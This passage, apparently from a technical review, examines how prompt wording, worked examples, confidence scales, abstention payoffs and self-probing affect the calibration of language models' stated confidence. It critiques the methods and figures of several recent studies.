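| Meaning of the number, same scale | "the probability that it is correct (0.0 to 1.0)" | "a confidence score quantifying how confident you are" |
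| Name for the answer | "your best guess" | "your answer" |
| Description of uncertainty | None | "Take your uncertainty in the prompt, the task difficulty, your knowledge availability…" |
| Worked examples | None | One or five questions with an answer and a confidence |

Asking for the probability of being correct helped the small models more than any other change. The large models gained more from other changes, though the prompt that worked best for them also asked for a probability. This wording may help because a probability of being correct has a definite meaning and can be checked against the share of right answers. "How confident you are" could also refer to a strength of feeling, and 90% in that sense would not be an estimate of how often the model is right.

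The comparison in the first row does not isolate the effect of the wording, because the scale also changes from percentages to decimals and the label before the model's number changes from "Confidence:" to "Probability:". Yang and colleagues also tested a prompt that asks for a confidence score between 0.0 and 1.0. Comparing it with the probability prompt removes the difference in scale but not in labels. The second row, based on the one-stage prompt of Tian and colleagues, keeps the scale fixed.

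Differences between prompts may explain why, in early studies, Tian and colleagues found models' stated confidence well calibrated and Xiong and colleagues found it poorly calibrated. Yang and colleagues ran the plain prompts from both studies on the same models and questions, and the prompt from Tian and colleagues gave better calibrated numbers, particularly with large models. That prompt asks for a best guess and the probability that it is correct, from 0 to 1, while the prompt from Xiong and colleagues asks for an answer and "your confidence in this answer", from 0 to 100. Because the prompts differ in several ways, the comparison does not show which difference matters.

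Replacing "best guess" with "answer" isolates one change in wording. "Best guess" implies that the answer may be wrong, which might make a model more likely to follow it with a low number. But this was not the most effective change for either group of models.

### Describing the sources of uncertainty

The added description tells the model to consider the difficulty of the task, its own knowledge and "other sources of uncertainty". The model doesn't have to write about these before giving its number, as it would if asked for a chain of thought. Worked examples improved the large models' scores more than simpler prompt changes did. The combined prompt that worked best for the large models also includes the description, but that result doesn't show how much the description contributed.

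Its version for probabilities asks how likely it is that the answer is "correct or plausible". Many wrong answers are plausible, so a model that takes this literally should give a number higher than the probability of being correct. The problem is worst on TruthfulQA, where the wrong options are popular misconceptions. The version for percentages also mentions plausibility but adds that the score should ideally match "the empirical accuracy of your answer", which conflicts with counting plausible wrong answers. A prompt writer can easily avoid these problems by mentioning only correctness.

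### Worked examples with confidence scores

The prompt with one example shows a multiple-choice question about what a fox was looking for in the forest, with the answer "pretty flowers" and a confidence of 47%. The prompt with five examples adds four more questions, with confidences of 89%, 77%, 24% and 8%. Yang and colleagues chose the five values to cover most of the range, so that the examples would not favour any particular score.

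Examples improved the large models' scores more than a simple change of wording did, but made the small models' scores clearly worse. The smallest model, Gemma 1.1 2B, often copied a confidence from the examples instead of judging its own answer. Yang and colleagues discarded every reply whose confidence matched one of the examples and left this model out of the comparison of prompts. Its scores were also nearly independent of its accuracy.

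The copying was visible because models seldom state 47% or 89% on their own. If the examples had used 90% and 80%, copied scores would have looked ordinary. The filter can still remove some replies that weren't copied, so anyone who uses it should report how many replies it removed for each prompt.

The five examples could improve calibration in two ways. Their confidences average 49%, far below what these models usually state, so the model may simply give lower numbers after seeing them. The model could also learn to give weak answers low numbers, because the correct answers in the examples have higher confidences than the wrong ones. The correct answer about place value has 77%, and "Environment of Italy", an oddly worded but essentially correct answer for Europe's largest silk producer, has 89%. The three wrong answers have 47%, 24% and 8%.

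An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the five questions and answers but shuffling the confidences among them, so that some wrong answers have high scores. If ECE improves as much as with the original examples, the lower numbers are responsible. If the original examples give a higher AUROC than the shuffled ones, the pairing of confidences with answers matters as well.

It is unclear whether a change of wording alone improves discrimination, since Yang and colleagues do not report AUROC. They do report resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. Resolution was generally low because most models' scores clustered in a narrow range, and the increase they point out, from the combined prompt, was marginal. That prompt did clearly separate GPT-4o's scores for right and wrong answers, but there is no comparable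 evidence for wording changes alone.

### Two wordings that agree and still differ

In *Look It Up*, a study of how models use their built-in web search, Kale (2025) tested how stable stated confidences are across two nearly identical requests. The current version of the paper dates the experiments to August 2026. Each model answered 100 factual questions twice, once with the instruction to "rate your confidence in the answer between 0 and 1" and once with the instruction to "accompany your answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1". Without web search, the correlation between the two sets of confidences was 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.85 for GPT-5. With web search, it was 0.86 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.84 for GPT-5.

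These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. The correlation can be 1 even if one wording always produces much higher numbers than the other. In the following invented example, a model gives the same ten answers under two wordings, and six of them are right.

| Answers | Number right | Confidence, wording 1 | Confidence, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
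| First five | 4 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Last five | 2 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Wording 2 lowers every confidence by 0.30, so the correlation between the two sets of confidences is 1. Under wording 1, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 for the first five answers and 0.45 for the last five, which gives an ECE of 0.30. Under wording 2, both gaps are 0.15, so the ECE is 0.15. AUROC is 0.71 under both wordings because they rank the answers in the same order.

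A high correlation therefore suggests that two wordings produce similar rankings of answers, but doesn't show that they are equally well calibrated. Kale does not give a separate ECE for each wording. The study also doesn't compare replies to the same wording given twice, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.85 and 1 comes from the change in wording rather than from random variation between replies.

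The rest of the setup can matter more than such a small change. In the main experiment, Kale kept the request fixed on 783 questions and gave the models access to web search. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 73% to 87%, but its ECE also rose, from 0.08 to 0.21, and the three other models showed the same pattern. Kale attributes the higher ECE to overconfidence. But if a model is right 87% of the time, its average stated confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most 13 percentage points, even if it always states 100%. Unless the figures contain an error, an ECE of 0.21 therefore means that the model was also underconfident on many answers. Either way, the confidence prompt is worth testing again after adding a search tool.

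### Measuring the change on each question

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, use a measure that does register a change of level. For each question, they collect the confidences a model states under several prompts and take their standard deviation, counting only prompts that led to an equivalent answer. They average this over all N questions and subtract the result from 1:

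robustness = 1 − (1/N) × Σᵢ SDᵢ.

A robustness of 1 means the confidence never changed. In the invented example above, the two confidences for each question are 0.30 apart, so their standard deviation is 0.15 and the robustness is 0.85, even though the correlation is perfect.

The study covers GPT-4o and ten open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters, on four sets of factual questions with free-text answers. Each model answered first and then received a separate request for its confidence. When the researchers varied the request for the answer, for example from "Answer the question with minimal words" to "Provide an answer for the question without explanation", robustness averaged 0.986, which corresponds to an average standard deviation of 0.014. When they varied the request for confidence, robustness averaged 0.913, which corresponds to an average standard deviation of 0.087. With only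 two wordings, a standard deviation of 0.087 would mean that the two confidences differed by about 17 percentage points.

The wording of the answer request mattered little partly because the model then received almost the same text when asked for its confidence. The measure also leaves out cases where the new wording changed the answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure subjects, this excluded about 36% of the prompts. The 0.986 figure therefore understates the full effect of rewording the question.

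The 0.913 doesn't measure wording alone either, because the seven confidence requests include three numerical scales and two lists of phrases such as "Almost Certain". Two of the requests differ only in whether they ask for "the probability that your answer is correct" or "the confidence that your answer is correct", both from 0 to 1. A third asks for "certainty", but as printed it also changes the scale to 0 to 10. Confidences from the requests that differed in scale or in a single term generally correlated more strongly with one another than with those from the lists of phrases. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less consistent than larger ones, especially when they had to choose a phrase from a lettered list.

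A small average change in confidence can include large changes on individual questions. One trivia question asks which element with an atomic weight of 22 has the symbol Ti. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave the same answer under ten versions of the answer request, but then stated a confidence of 1 five times and 0 five times. A mistake in the question may have contributed to this variation, since 22 is titanium's atomic number, not its atomic weight. If confidence varied this much on 1 question in 36 and never changed on the rest, the average standard deviation would be only 0.014.

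High robustness also doesn't show that a confidence score is good, since a model that gives nearly every answer the same high number is very robust but not very useful. On PopQA, the stated confidences had a robustness of 0.98 under changes to the answer request, but their ECE was 0.61 and their AUROC only 0.66. Xia and colleagues also sampled different answers to the same question and found that stated confidence barely changed with the answer's meaning. On average, it differed by only 0.03 to 0.08 more between answers with different meanings than between equivalent answers, depending on the dataset.

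### A pull towards high numbers

Experiments on activations help explain why the level is so easy to move. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its answer with an integer from 0 to 99. The researchers looked at the position just before the model writes this number, where it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Their measure is the target set logit difference (TSLD):

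TSLD = mean logit of {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − mean logit of {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}.

If a number takes more than one token, only the first counts. A positive TSLD means that the model favours high numbers. TSLD is logarithmic, so a drop of 3 means that the odds of a typical high number against a typical low one fall by a factor of e³, or about 20. In the overconfident PopQA cases, Llama's average TSLD was 4.79, so a typical high number was about 120 times as probable as a typical low one.

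Zhao and colleagues then replaced each wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one and recorded the change in TSLD. This change correlated with the change in the model's stated confidence, at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama. In one group of cases, the model gave the correct answer much less confidence than its own wrong answer. Rewording the prompt to lower all confidences equally can't fix these cases, because the wrong answer would still get more confidence than the correct one.

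The researchers traced the tendency to give high numbers in these cases to a small set of components, mostly in the network's middle and late layers. Many of the same components appeared on three different datasets, which suggests that the tendency is general and does not depend on particular questions. A request that strengthens or weakens it would raise or lower confidence on all questions, which fits the overall shifts in confidence that researchers see when they vary the wording.

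Adjusting these components also shows the risk of tuning a prompt for ECE alone. The table gives results on PopQA when the researchers left the model unchanged, shifted the components' activations moderately, or replaced them with an average value.

| Model | Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Moderate shift | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Overwriting | 0.295 | 0.244 |
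| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Moderate shift | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Overwriting | 0.018 | 0.161 |

For Llama, overwriting the activations gave almost perfect calibration but a worse Brier score than the moderate shift. The interventions changed only the confidence, not the answers, so the worse score must come from lower resolution, meaning that the confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones less well. A prompt wording that makes a model state the same modest confidence for every answer would have the same effect.

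### Telling the model to be cautious

A prompt can also try to raise or lower the model's stated confidence directly, by telling it to be cautious or confident. Such an instruction is useful only if it affects some answers more than others. If it just lowers every 0.9 to 0.7, temperature scaling with a b of about 0.39 does the same without changing the prompt.

A user who has some questions with known answers can compare how much the instruction lowers average confidence on right answers and on wrong ones. If the two drops are about equal, the instruction probably just lowers confidence overall. If confidence falls much more on wrong answers, the instruction probably improves discrimination too, which the user can check by computing AUROC. Mei and colleagues tested a similarly cautious instruction, which told the model to look for flaws, but they did not report the AUROC needed for this check.

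### Announcing payoffs for right, wrong and withheld answers

Another approach is to tell the model what a mistake costs and let it decide whether to answer. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, combine three elements in one prompt:

- a request for a confidence score along with the answer;
- announced payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know";
- five principles of responsible speech, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence".

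The payoffs are only words in the prompt, and the model receives no actual reward. They nevertheless imply a threshold. If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. This exceeds the 0.4 for withholding it only when p is above 0.7. For payoffs of α for a right answer, −β for a wrong one and γ for withholding, the model should answer when

p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

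The prompt writer can make the model more selective by raising the threshold γ. Whether the model follows the threshold depends on how well it judges p and whether it acts on that judgement.

A lower error rate among the given answers doesn't prove that the model chose well which questions to answer, because a model that refuses most questions can also have few errors. Zong and colleagues therefore asked for a best guess after every "I don't know". The guesses show what share of its wrong answers the model withheld and what share of its right answers it gave. Adding these two shares and subtracting 1 gives informedness, J, which is 0 when the model withholds right and wrong answers equally often and 1 when it withholds all the wrong answers and none of the right ones. If answering and withholding count as two levels of confidence, AUROC equals (1 + J)/2, so J measures discrimination.

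The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA. The threshold method ranks all answers by stated confidence and keeps the highest-ranked ones, matching the number of questions answered with I-CALM.

| Method | Questions answered | Errors among given answers | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 99.4% | 0.044 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% | 0.345 |
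| Threshold on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% | 0.482 |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 0.444 |

Allowing the model to say "I don't know" produced the lowest error rate, but the model then withheld more than half of its right answers. With the same instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, while Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2%. An instruction to abstain "when uncertain" doesn't specify how uncertain a model must be before it abstains.

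For GPT-5 mini, the payoffs and principles improved calibration but not discrimination. Over all questions, ECE was 0.104 with I-CALM and 0.172 with the threshold method. Accuracy with forced guesses was similar, at about 45% and 46%, so better answers do not explain the lower ECE. But I-CALM was slightly worse at picking out mistakes, with a J equivalent to an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.74 for the threshold method.

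Results were better on Gemini and Llama, where I-CALM separated wrong answers from right ones better than the threshold method did when the two methods answered about the same number of questions. The added text therefore did more than make these models answer less often. Averaged over the three models, I-CALM's J was 28.7% higher than that of the strongest alternative.

Zong and colleagues also varied the parts of the prompt across 15 combinations of models and datasets. The reward for withholding an answer had the strongest effect on selective answering. The request for confidence kept the models from withholding too much, and the principles focused withholding on answers that were likely to be wrong. This suggests that the principles helped the models distinguish right answers from wrong ones, whereas a higher reward for "I don't know" can make a model withhold more of both.

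Payoffs are most useful when the reply goes straight to a reader, with no software to check a score. Where software can filter the replies, a stated confidence is more flexible because the operator can change the threshold later without running the questions again with a new prompt, as payoffs would require. The GPT-5 mini result also shows that the model's own decision isn't always better than a simple cut-off.

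## The confidence scale and the answer format

The person who writes an elicitation prompt also chooses how the model expresses its confidence. The usual options are a decimal from 0 to 1, a percentage, an integer on a shorter scale such as 0 to 10, a letter grade, or a phrase such as "likely". A program then turns the reply into a probability. For a number c on a scale from l to u, the conversion is

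ĉ = (c − l) / (u − l),

so 18 on a scale from 0 to 20 becomes 0.9. Letters and phrases have no such formula, so someone has to choose a value for each or estimate it from data.

### Round numbers on the 0 to 100 scale

A scale from 0 to 100 offers 101 values, but models use few of them. In *Rescaling Confidence*, Dai (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models (Maverick and Scout) and two Qwen3 models (235 and 30 billion parameters) on 1,000 MMLU questions, all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and the 817 TruthfulQA questions in multiple-choice form. The prompt asked for an answer and then an integer between a lowest number ("no confidence at all") and a highest ("absolute certainty"), and only those two numbers changed between conditions.

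On the 0 to 100 scale, each model used between 15 and 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68.4% of its answers, GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick gave 90 for 35.6%. Cacioli reports that smaller models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage.

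The same confidence score also corresponds to different accuracy on different benchmarks. When GPT-5.2 stated a confidence of 95, it was right 89% of the time on MMLU, 85% on GSM8K and 81% on TruthfulQA.

### Comparing scales with meta-d′

Dai compares the scales with meta-d′, a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people judge their own decisions. The calculation has four steps:

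1. Convert each reply to ĉ and count it as "high" if it exceeds a cut-off t, either 0.9 or 0.95.
2. Compute the hit rate, P(ĉ > t | right answer), and the false-alarm rate, P(ĉ > t | wrong answer).
3. Find meta-d′. The ordinary d′ describes performance on the task itself, and meta-d′ is the d′ at which an ideal observer's confidence would produce these two rates.
4. Divide meta-d′ by the model's actual d′ to get the efficiency ratio.

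A meta-d′ of 0 means confidence carries no information about correctness. A ratio of 1 means it captures all the information available from the task, and a lower ratio means some is lost. The table shows the ratio for each scale, averaged over the three datasets.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
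| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The 0 to 20 scale had the highest ratio for all six models, and Dai found that its advantage over the 0 to 100 scale was statistically significant for each. The 0 to 5 scale had the lowest meta-d′ for every model. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point between scales, so better answers don't explain these differences.

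Dai attributes the result to familiar numbers such as 90, 95 and 100, which models give more often because they are common in text. On MMLU, Llama 4 Maverick assigned 92.4% of its probability to multiples of five on the 0 to 100 scale and 67.3% on the 0 to 20 scale. The two figures measure different things, because each step on the 0 to 20 scale is worth five percentage points. On that scale, 18 and 19 mean 90% and 95%. The shorter scale therefore offers exactly the values that models already use in about nine out of ten replies on the longer one. If it helps, the reason must be that models spread their answers differently across those values when the familiar numbers are missing.

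### Does the cut-off favour the 0 to 20 scale?

The same cut-off covers a different set of replies on each scale.

| Scale | Replies that count as high at 0.9 | At 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 19 and 20 | 20 |
| 0–50 | 46 to 50 | 48 to 50 |
| 0–100 | 91 to 100 | 96 to 100 |

An invented example shows why this matters. A model has three levels of confidence, which it uses for right and wrong answers as follows.

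| Confidence | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 50% | 40% |
| 93% | 30% | 10% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% |

On a 0 to 100 scale, the model replies 97, 93 or 80. If only confidence above 0.9 counts as high, the first two qualify, and the hit rate (the share of correct answers rated high) is 80%, while the false-alarm rate (the share of wrong answers rated high) is 50%. On a 0 to 10 scale, the model rounds these replies to 10, 9 and 8. Only 10 then counts as high, so the rates become 50% and 40%. Signal detection theory converts each rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution, and the distance between the two rates is 0.84 on the first scale but 0.25 on the second. The model still ranks its answers in the same order, so the AUROC is 0.615 on both scales.

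In theory, meta-d′ doesn't depend on the cut-off, but the theory assumes that confidence follows smooth distributions, and replies that cluster on two or three numbers don't. GPT-5.2's most common reply, 95, counts as high at the first cut-off and as low at the second, so results for both would be a useful check. Dai states that the paper reports both, but its tables give one set of values and none is labelled 0.95. The paper reports AUROC, which needs no cut-off, only for the 0 to 100 scale. Neither measure can therefore confirm the advantage of the 0 to 20 scale. Dai also repeated part of the comparison at higher sampling temperatures and with other prompts. The advantage stayed at 0.03 for GPT-5.2, but those tests used the same ratio.

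ECE, which doesn't use the cut-off, was also lowest on the 0 to 20 scale for all six models. For GPT-5.2 it was 0.05, compared with 0.08 on the 0 to 100 scale. But much of this gain seems to come from how the answers were grouped into bins. Dai recomputed ECE on MMLU for two models, using bins that each held the same number of answers.

| Model | ECE with bins of equal width, 0–100 → 0–20 | ECE with equal numbers of answers per bin, 0–100 → 0–20 |
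|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.082 → 0.054 | 0.051 → 0.048 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.115 → 0.082 | 0.078 → 0.075 |

With equal numbers of answers per bin, the improvement shrinks to 0.003 for both models.

Another problem with the efficiency ratio is its denominator, d′, which measures performance on the task and so should hardly change when accuracy doesn't. When Llama 4 Scout switched from the 0 to 100 scale to the 0 to 20 scale, the ratio rose by 9% but meta-d′ rose by only 2%, from 1.52 to 1.55, so most of the gain must come from a lower d′. d′ was also designed for telling two kinds of signal apart, and Dai doesn't explain how to compute it for questions with four options or a free numerical answer.

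Some of the paper's basic figures contradict one another. Let R be the share of right answers to which a model gives 100, and W the share of wrong ones. No answer can score higher than 100, so

AUROC ≤ (1 − W) + RW/2.

On MMLU, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 to 66.1% of its answers, and 83% of these were right, compared with 82% of all its answers. It therefore gave 100 to about 67% of its right answers (R) and 62% of its wrong ones (W), which limits AUROC to about 0.59. The average limit over the three datasets is about 0.62, but the paper reports an AUROC of 0.79. Accuracy on GSM8K is also suspiciously low. GPT-5.2 scored 78% after writing a step-by-step solution, while GPT-4 reached 93.6% in Xiong and colleagues' 2023 tests. The scoring may have marked right answers as wrong.

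Cacioli cites a much more negative result, in which tests based on the same signal detection theory classified the stated confidence of all seven frontier models tested as invalid. A 0 to 20 scale is easy to try, but the evidence doesn't justify preferring it without a test that reports AUROC for both scales.

### Raised lower bounds and odd ranges

Dai also raised the lower end of the scale while keeping 100 at the top. A scale from 20 to 100 made no significant difference. A scale from 60 to 100 lowered the efficiency ratio of every model, for example from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.78 to 0.55 for Qwen3 235B.

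The cut-off probably contributes to this drop. On a 60 to 100 scale, a reply of 95 converts to 0.875 and no longer counts as high, although it still does on a 40 to 100 scale. But the replies also became less varied. For GPT-5.2, the middle 90% of replies spanned 12.4 points on the 0 to 100 scale and only about 3 points on the 60 to 100 scale (7.2% of its range). The instruction that 60 means no confidence also conflicts with the ordinary meaning of a percentage. If a model writes 90 as an ordinary 90% chance of being right, the reply converts to 0.75.

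Models tend to give round numbers even when the scale has unusual endpoints. On a scale from 0 to 73, 76.8% of GPT-5.2's replies were multiples of five, compared with 94.2% on the standard scale, and its efficiency ratio fell to 0.85. Two other ranges of about the same width, 14 to 86 and 7 to 79, gave nearly identical results. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 8.6% (GPT-5.2) and 21.2% (Qwen3 30B) of replies fell clearly outside the range. Even changing the top of the scale from 100 to 97 lowered every model's efficiency ratio by about 0.02. Such ranges have no practical use, because a program can convert answers from a familiar scale to any other.

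### Phrases and the numbers behind them

Tian and colleagues had models choose a phrase from a list that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They converted the phrases into probabilities in two ways. The first used a survey in which 123 people on social media had said what probability they took each phrase to mean. The second gave each phrase the accuracy of the answers the model labelled with it. If a model labelled 50 answers "likely" and 30 were correct, "likely" became 0.6.

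Fitting the values requires questions with known answers. Tian and colleagues split each dataset into five parts, fitted the values on four and measured calibration on the fifth. The table shows ECE for a single numerical guess, phrases with survey values, and phrases with fitted values, in that order.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.068 → 0.062 → 0.058 | 0.234 → 0.166 → 0.064 | 0.389 → 0.306 → 0.125 |
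| GPT-4 | 0.024 → 0.051 → 0.056 | 0.201 → 0.148 → 0.028 | 0.350 → 0.241 → 0.082 |
| Claude 1 | 0.049 → 0.053 → 0.074 | 0.265 → 0.253 → 0.089 | 0.440 → 0.443 → 0.139 |
| Claude 2 | 0.072 → 0.085 → 0.060 | 0.204 → 0.238 → 0.049 | 0.345 → 0.381 → 0.099 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.071 → 0.179 → 0.077 | 0.196 → 0.071 → 0.019 | 0.386 → 0.376 → 0.047 |

With survey values, phrases had lower ECE than numbers in 8 of 15 comparisons, which is no clear benefit. The large improvements on SciQ and TruthfulQA come from fitting the values to labelled data. Temperature scaling also uses labelled data, so temperature-scaled numbers are a fairer comparison. Fitted phrases still have lower ECE in 11 of 15 comparisons, but that method fits a separate value for each phrase on four fifths of the data, while temperature scaling fits one parameter on one fifth. A user could also fit a value to each commonly stated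 number.

Fitting improved calibration but not how well the confidences ranked the answers. The survey and fitted versions score the same answers, so a difference in selective-accuracy AUC must come from the order of the confidences or the way the data were split. AUC was lower with fitted values in 13 of 15 cases, and for Claude 2 on TruthfulQA it fell from 0.530 to 0.446. Rare phrases are a likely cause. Tian and colleagues kept the survey value only for phrases that did not occur in the fitting data, so a phrase that occurred once got a value of 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A user can avoid this by requiring a minimum number of answers per phrase, or by forcing the fitted values to keep the natural order of the phrases.

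Values fitted to one set of questions may also be wrong for other kinds of questions. The survey values for GPT-3.5's phrases were nearly right on TriviaQA but far too high on TruthfulQA, even though GPT-3.5 used less confident phrases there. The same phrase therefore probably goes with a different accuracy on each dataset, and values fitted to trivia would be too high for questions about misconceptions.

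The prompt can also define each phrase by giving it a range, as in the ten levels that Yoon and colleagues used. This removes the need for a survey, although a model may still choose a phrase for its everyday meaning and ignore the range. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used a similar scale in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They asked GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two larger open models to rate their own earlier answers to 1,000 factual questions with four options. The stated levels separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' token probabilities did. The researchers did not compare the phrases with a plain percentage, so it is unclear whether the phrases or the models' self-assessment caused the difference.

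### Percentages, decimals, letters and words

Yang and colleagues used otherwise nearly identical prompts to compare four answer formats on their eleven models from 2024: a percentage, a decimal from 0.0 to 1.0, a letter from A (very high confidence) to E (very low), and one of five words or phrases from "very high" to "very low". They show the results in a chart and do not list the scale among the changes that helped most.

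The way letters and words are converted to numbers also affects the comparison. The five levels correspond to values between 0.1 and 0.9, so even "very high" means only 0.9. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time and gives every answer its highest score. Its ECE is 0.15 if it states 100% but 0.05 if it says "very high", although neither score helps identify the wrong answers. The cap does harm on easy questions, where a model that is right 98% of the time has an ECE of at least 0.08 with these words.

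Letters have another drawback in multiple-choice tests, where the answer is usually a letter too. A reply of "A" could be the answer or the confidence, and a model might repeat the letter of its answer as its confidence.

The one direct comparison of decimals and percentages is *Calibrating LLM Judges* (late 2025), which tested both on models that grade other models' answers. The prompts with the best calibration, measured by the Kuiper statistic, used a 0 to 100 scale and allowed the judge to express uncertainty in its reasoning. This is modest support for percentages, because the study tested judging rather than answering questions, and the best prompts differed from the others in more than the scale.

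Percentages are also easier for a program to read correctly. If a model replies "95" on a 0 to 1 scale, the mistake is obvious, but a reply of "1" on a 0 to 100 scale could mean 1% or complete certainty. Reading a certain and correct answer as 1% adds 0.98 to its Brier score, nearly the maximum penalty. Requiring a percent sign in the reply makes such mistakes less likely.

### Replies that a program can't read

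Most elicitation prompts specify a layout, such as "Answer:" on one line and "Confidence:" on the next. In Dai's pilot tests without an instruction to give an integer, about 8% of replies contained a fraction or a range such as "85–90". The strict format also keeps models from adding remarks that qualify the number. Models don't always comply, however. Yang and colleagues wrote their program to recognize additional layouts, and they left out the Falcon and Mistral families because they had trouble getting them to use the right format. Their results therefore describe only models that follow such instructions reasonably well.

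A limit on reply length can also cause failures. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues allowed most of their models three tokens for an answer but gave DeepSeek's model 5,000, because it wrote at length despite the formatting instructions. With a three-token limit, its reply would probably have ended before the answer.

Dai excluded replies that did not follow the format, which is common practice but can bias the results. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions, and the program can read 80 of the replies. All 80 state 90% confidence and 64 are right, so accuracy is 80% and ECE is 0.10. The other 20 replies are mostly to hard questions, and only 6 are right. If the model also states 90% for these when asked again, overall accuracy is 70% and ECE is 0.20. Excluding the unreadable replies therefore halves the measured ECE, and a second prompt that got a readable number for all 100 questions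 would look worse even though the model is equally overconfident under both.

When responses have a readable answer but no confidence, the experimenter can check whether excluding them would bias the results by comparing their accuracy with that of the other responses. If the accuracy is about the same, excluding them probably has little effect on ECE. If it is lower, it is better to keep the answers and ask the model again for the confidence alone.

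Refusals need different treatment because they are valid replies. Yang and colleagues told their models to write "NO ANSWER" if they could not answer. Leaving refusals out raises accuracy if the model refuses mainly hard questions. Counting them as wrong answers with a confidence of 0 makes the model look even better, because each refusal then has no calibration error and ranks below every real answer. If the 20 unreadable replies in the example had been refusals scored this way, ECE would be 0.08, lower than the 0.10 for the readable replies alone. The share of refusals therefore belongs next to the calibration results as a separate figure, along with the model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

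## Asking the model to look again at its answer

After a model answers, the user can ask it about that answer. An ordinary two-stage prompt does this in the same conversation, without casting doubt on the answer. The user can also show the model the answer in a new conversation, present it as someone else's, or challenge it.

### Self-probing

Xiong and colleagues use two conversations for self-probing. In the first, the model answers the question. A program then opens a new conversation, shows the question with the answer under the label "Possible Answer", and asks "How likely is the above answer to be correct?" The model reasons briefly and then states a probability. The prompt specifies that this number is for the answer shown, "not the one you think correct". Without that clause, a model that answered the question again and reached a different answer might report its confidence in the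 new answer.

The idea of checking an answer in a new conversation comes from the common observation that people often find mistakes more easily in others' answers than in their own, because they become fixated on one line of thinking. A new conversation frees the model from the text of its first attempt, but the same model with the same knowledge does the checking, so it can again miss a mistake that comes from a false belief.

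Such mistakes can persist even in a new conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) took 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, had answered wrongly twice in the same conversation. When asked again in a new conversation, the model got none of them right. Tran selected these errors for their persistence, so the result overstates how often a new conversation fails. The result also concerns answers rather than confidence, and a model could still state less confidence in an error it can't correct.

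Xiong and colleagues tested self-probing on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with five datasets. It improved on the plain prompt more consistently with GPT-4. They show the results by dataset in a bar chart, without a table of values. On the four datasets other than school mathematics, GPT-4's ECE with the plain prompt ranged from 0.085 on business ethics to 0.18 on date calculations, and its AUROC ranged from 0.55 on yes-or-no questions to 0.68 on date calculations and business ethics. Across all their prompts, ECE improved more than AUROC, which on average stayed close to chance.

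The comparison doesn't show why self-probing helps. The self-probing prompt requires an explanation, which the plain prompt forbids. It also labels the answer "possible" without identifying who gave it. Any of these differences could lower confidence, even without a new conversation. Self-probing can rate existing answers, so an experimenter can compare it with other confidence prompts without changing accuracy. But it needs a second request for every question, which is one reason Xiong and colleagues recommend a top-k prompt to practitioners instead.

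### The same answer from the model or from the user

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. Chat models receive messages marked as the user's or the assistant's. In one version of the test, the user asks a question, the assistant's message contains the answer, and the user asks how confident the model is that "your answer" is correct. In the other, a single user message contains the question, the answer and a request for confidence in "the answer".

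They measured confidence in three ways:

- P(True), the probability the model assigns to the word "true" when asked whether the answer is correct;
- a percentage from 0 to 100;
- one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to evenly spaced values from 0 to 1.

The table shows results for six open models on MMLU, where each model rated all four options of every question. The first value in each cell is for answers attributed to the model, and the second is for the same answers attributed to the user.

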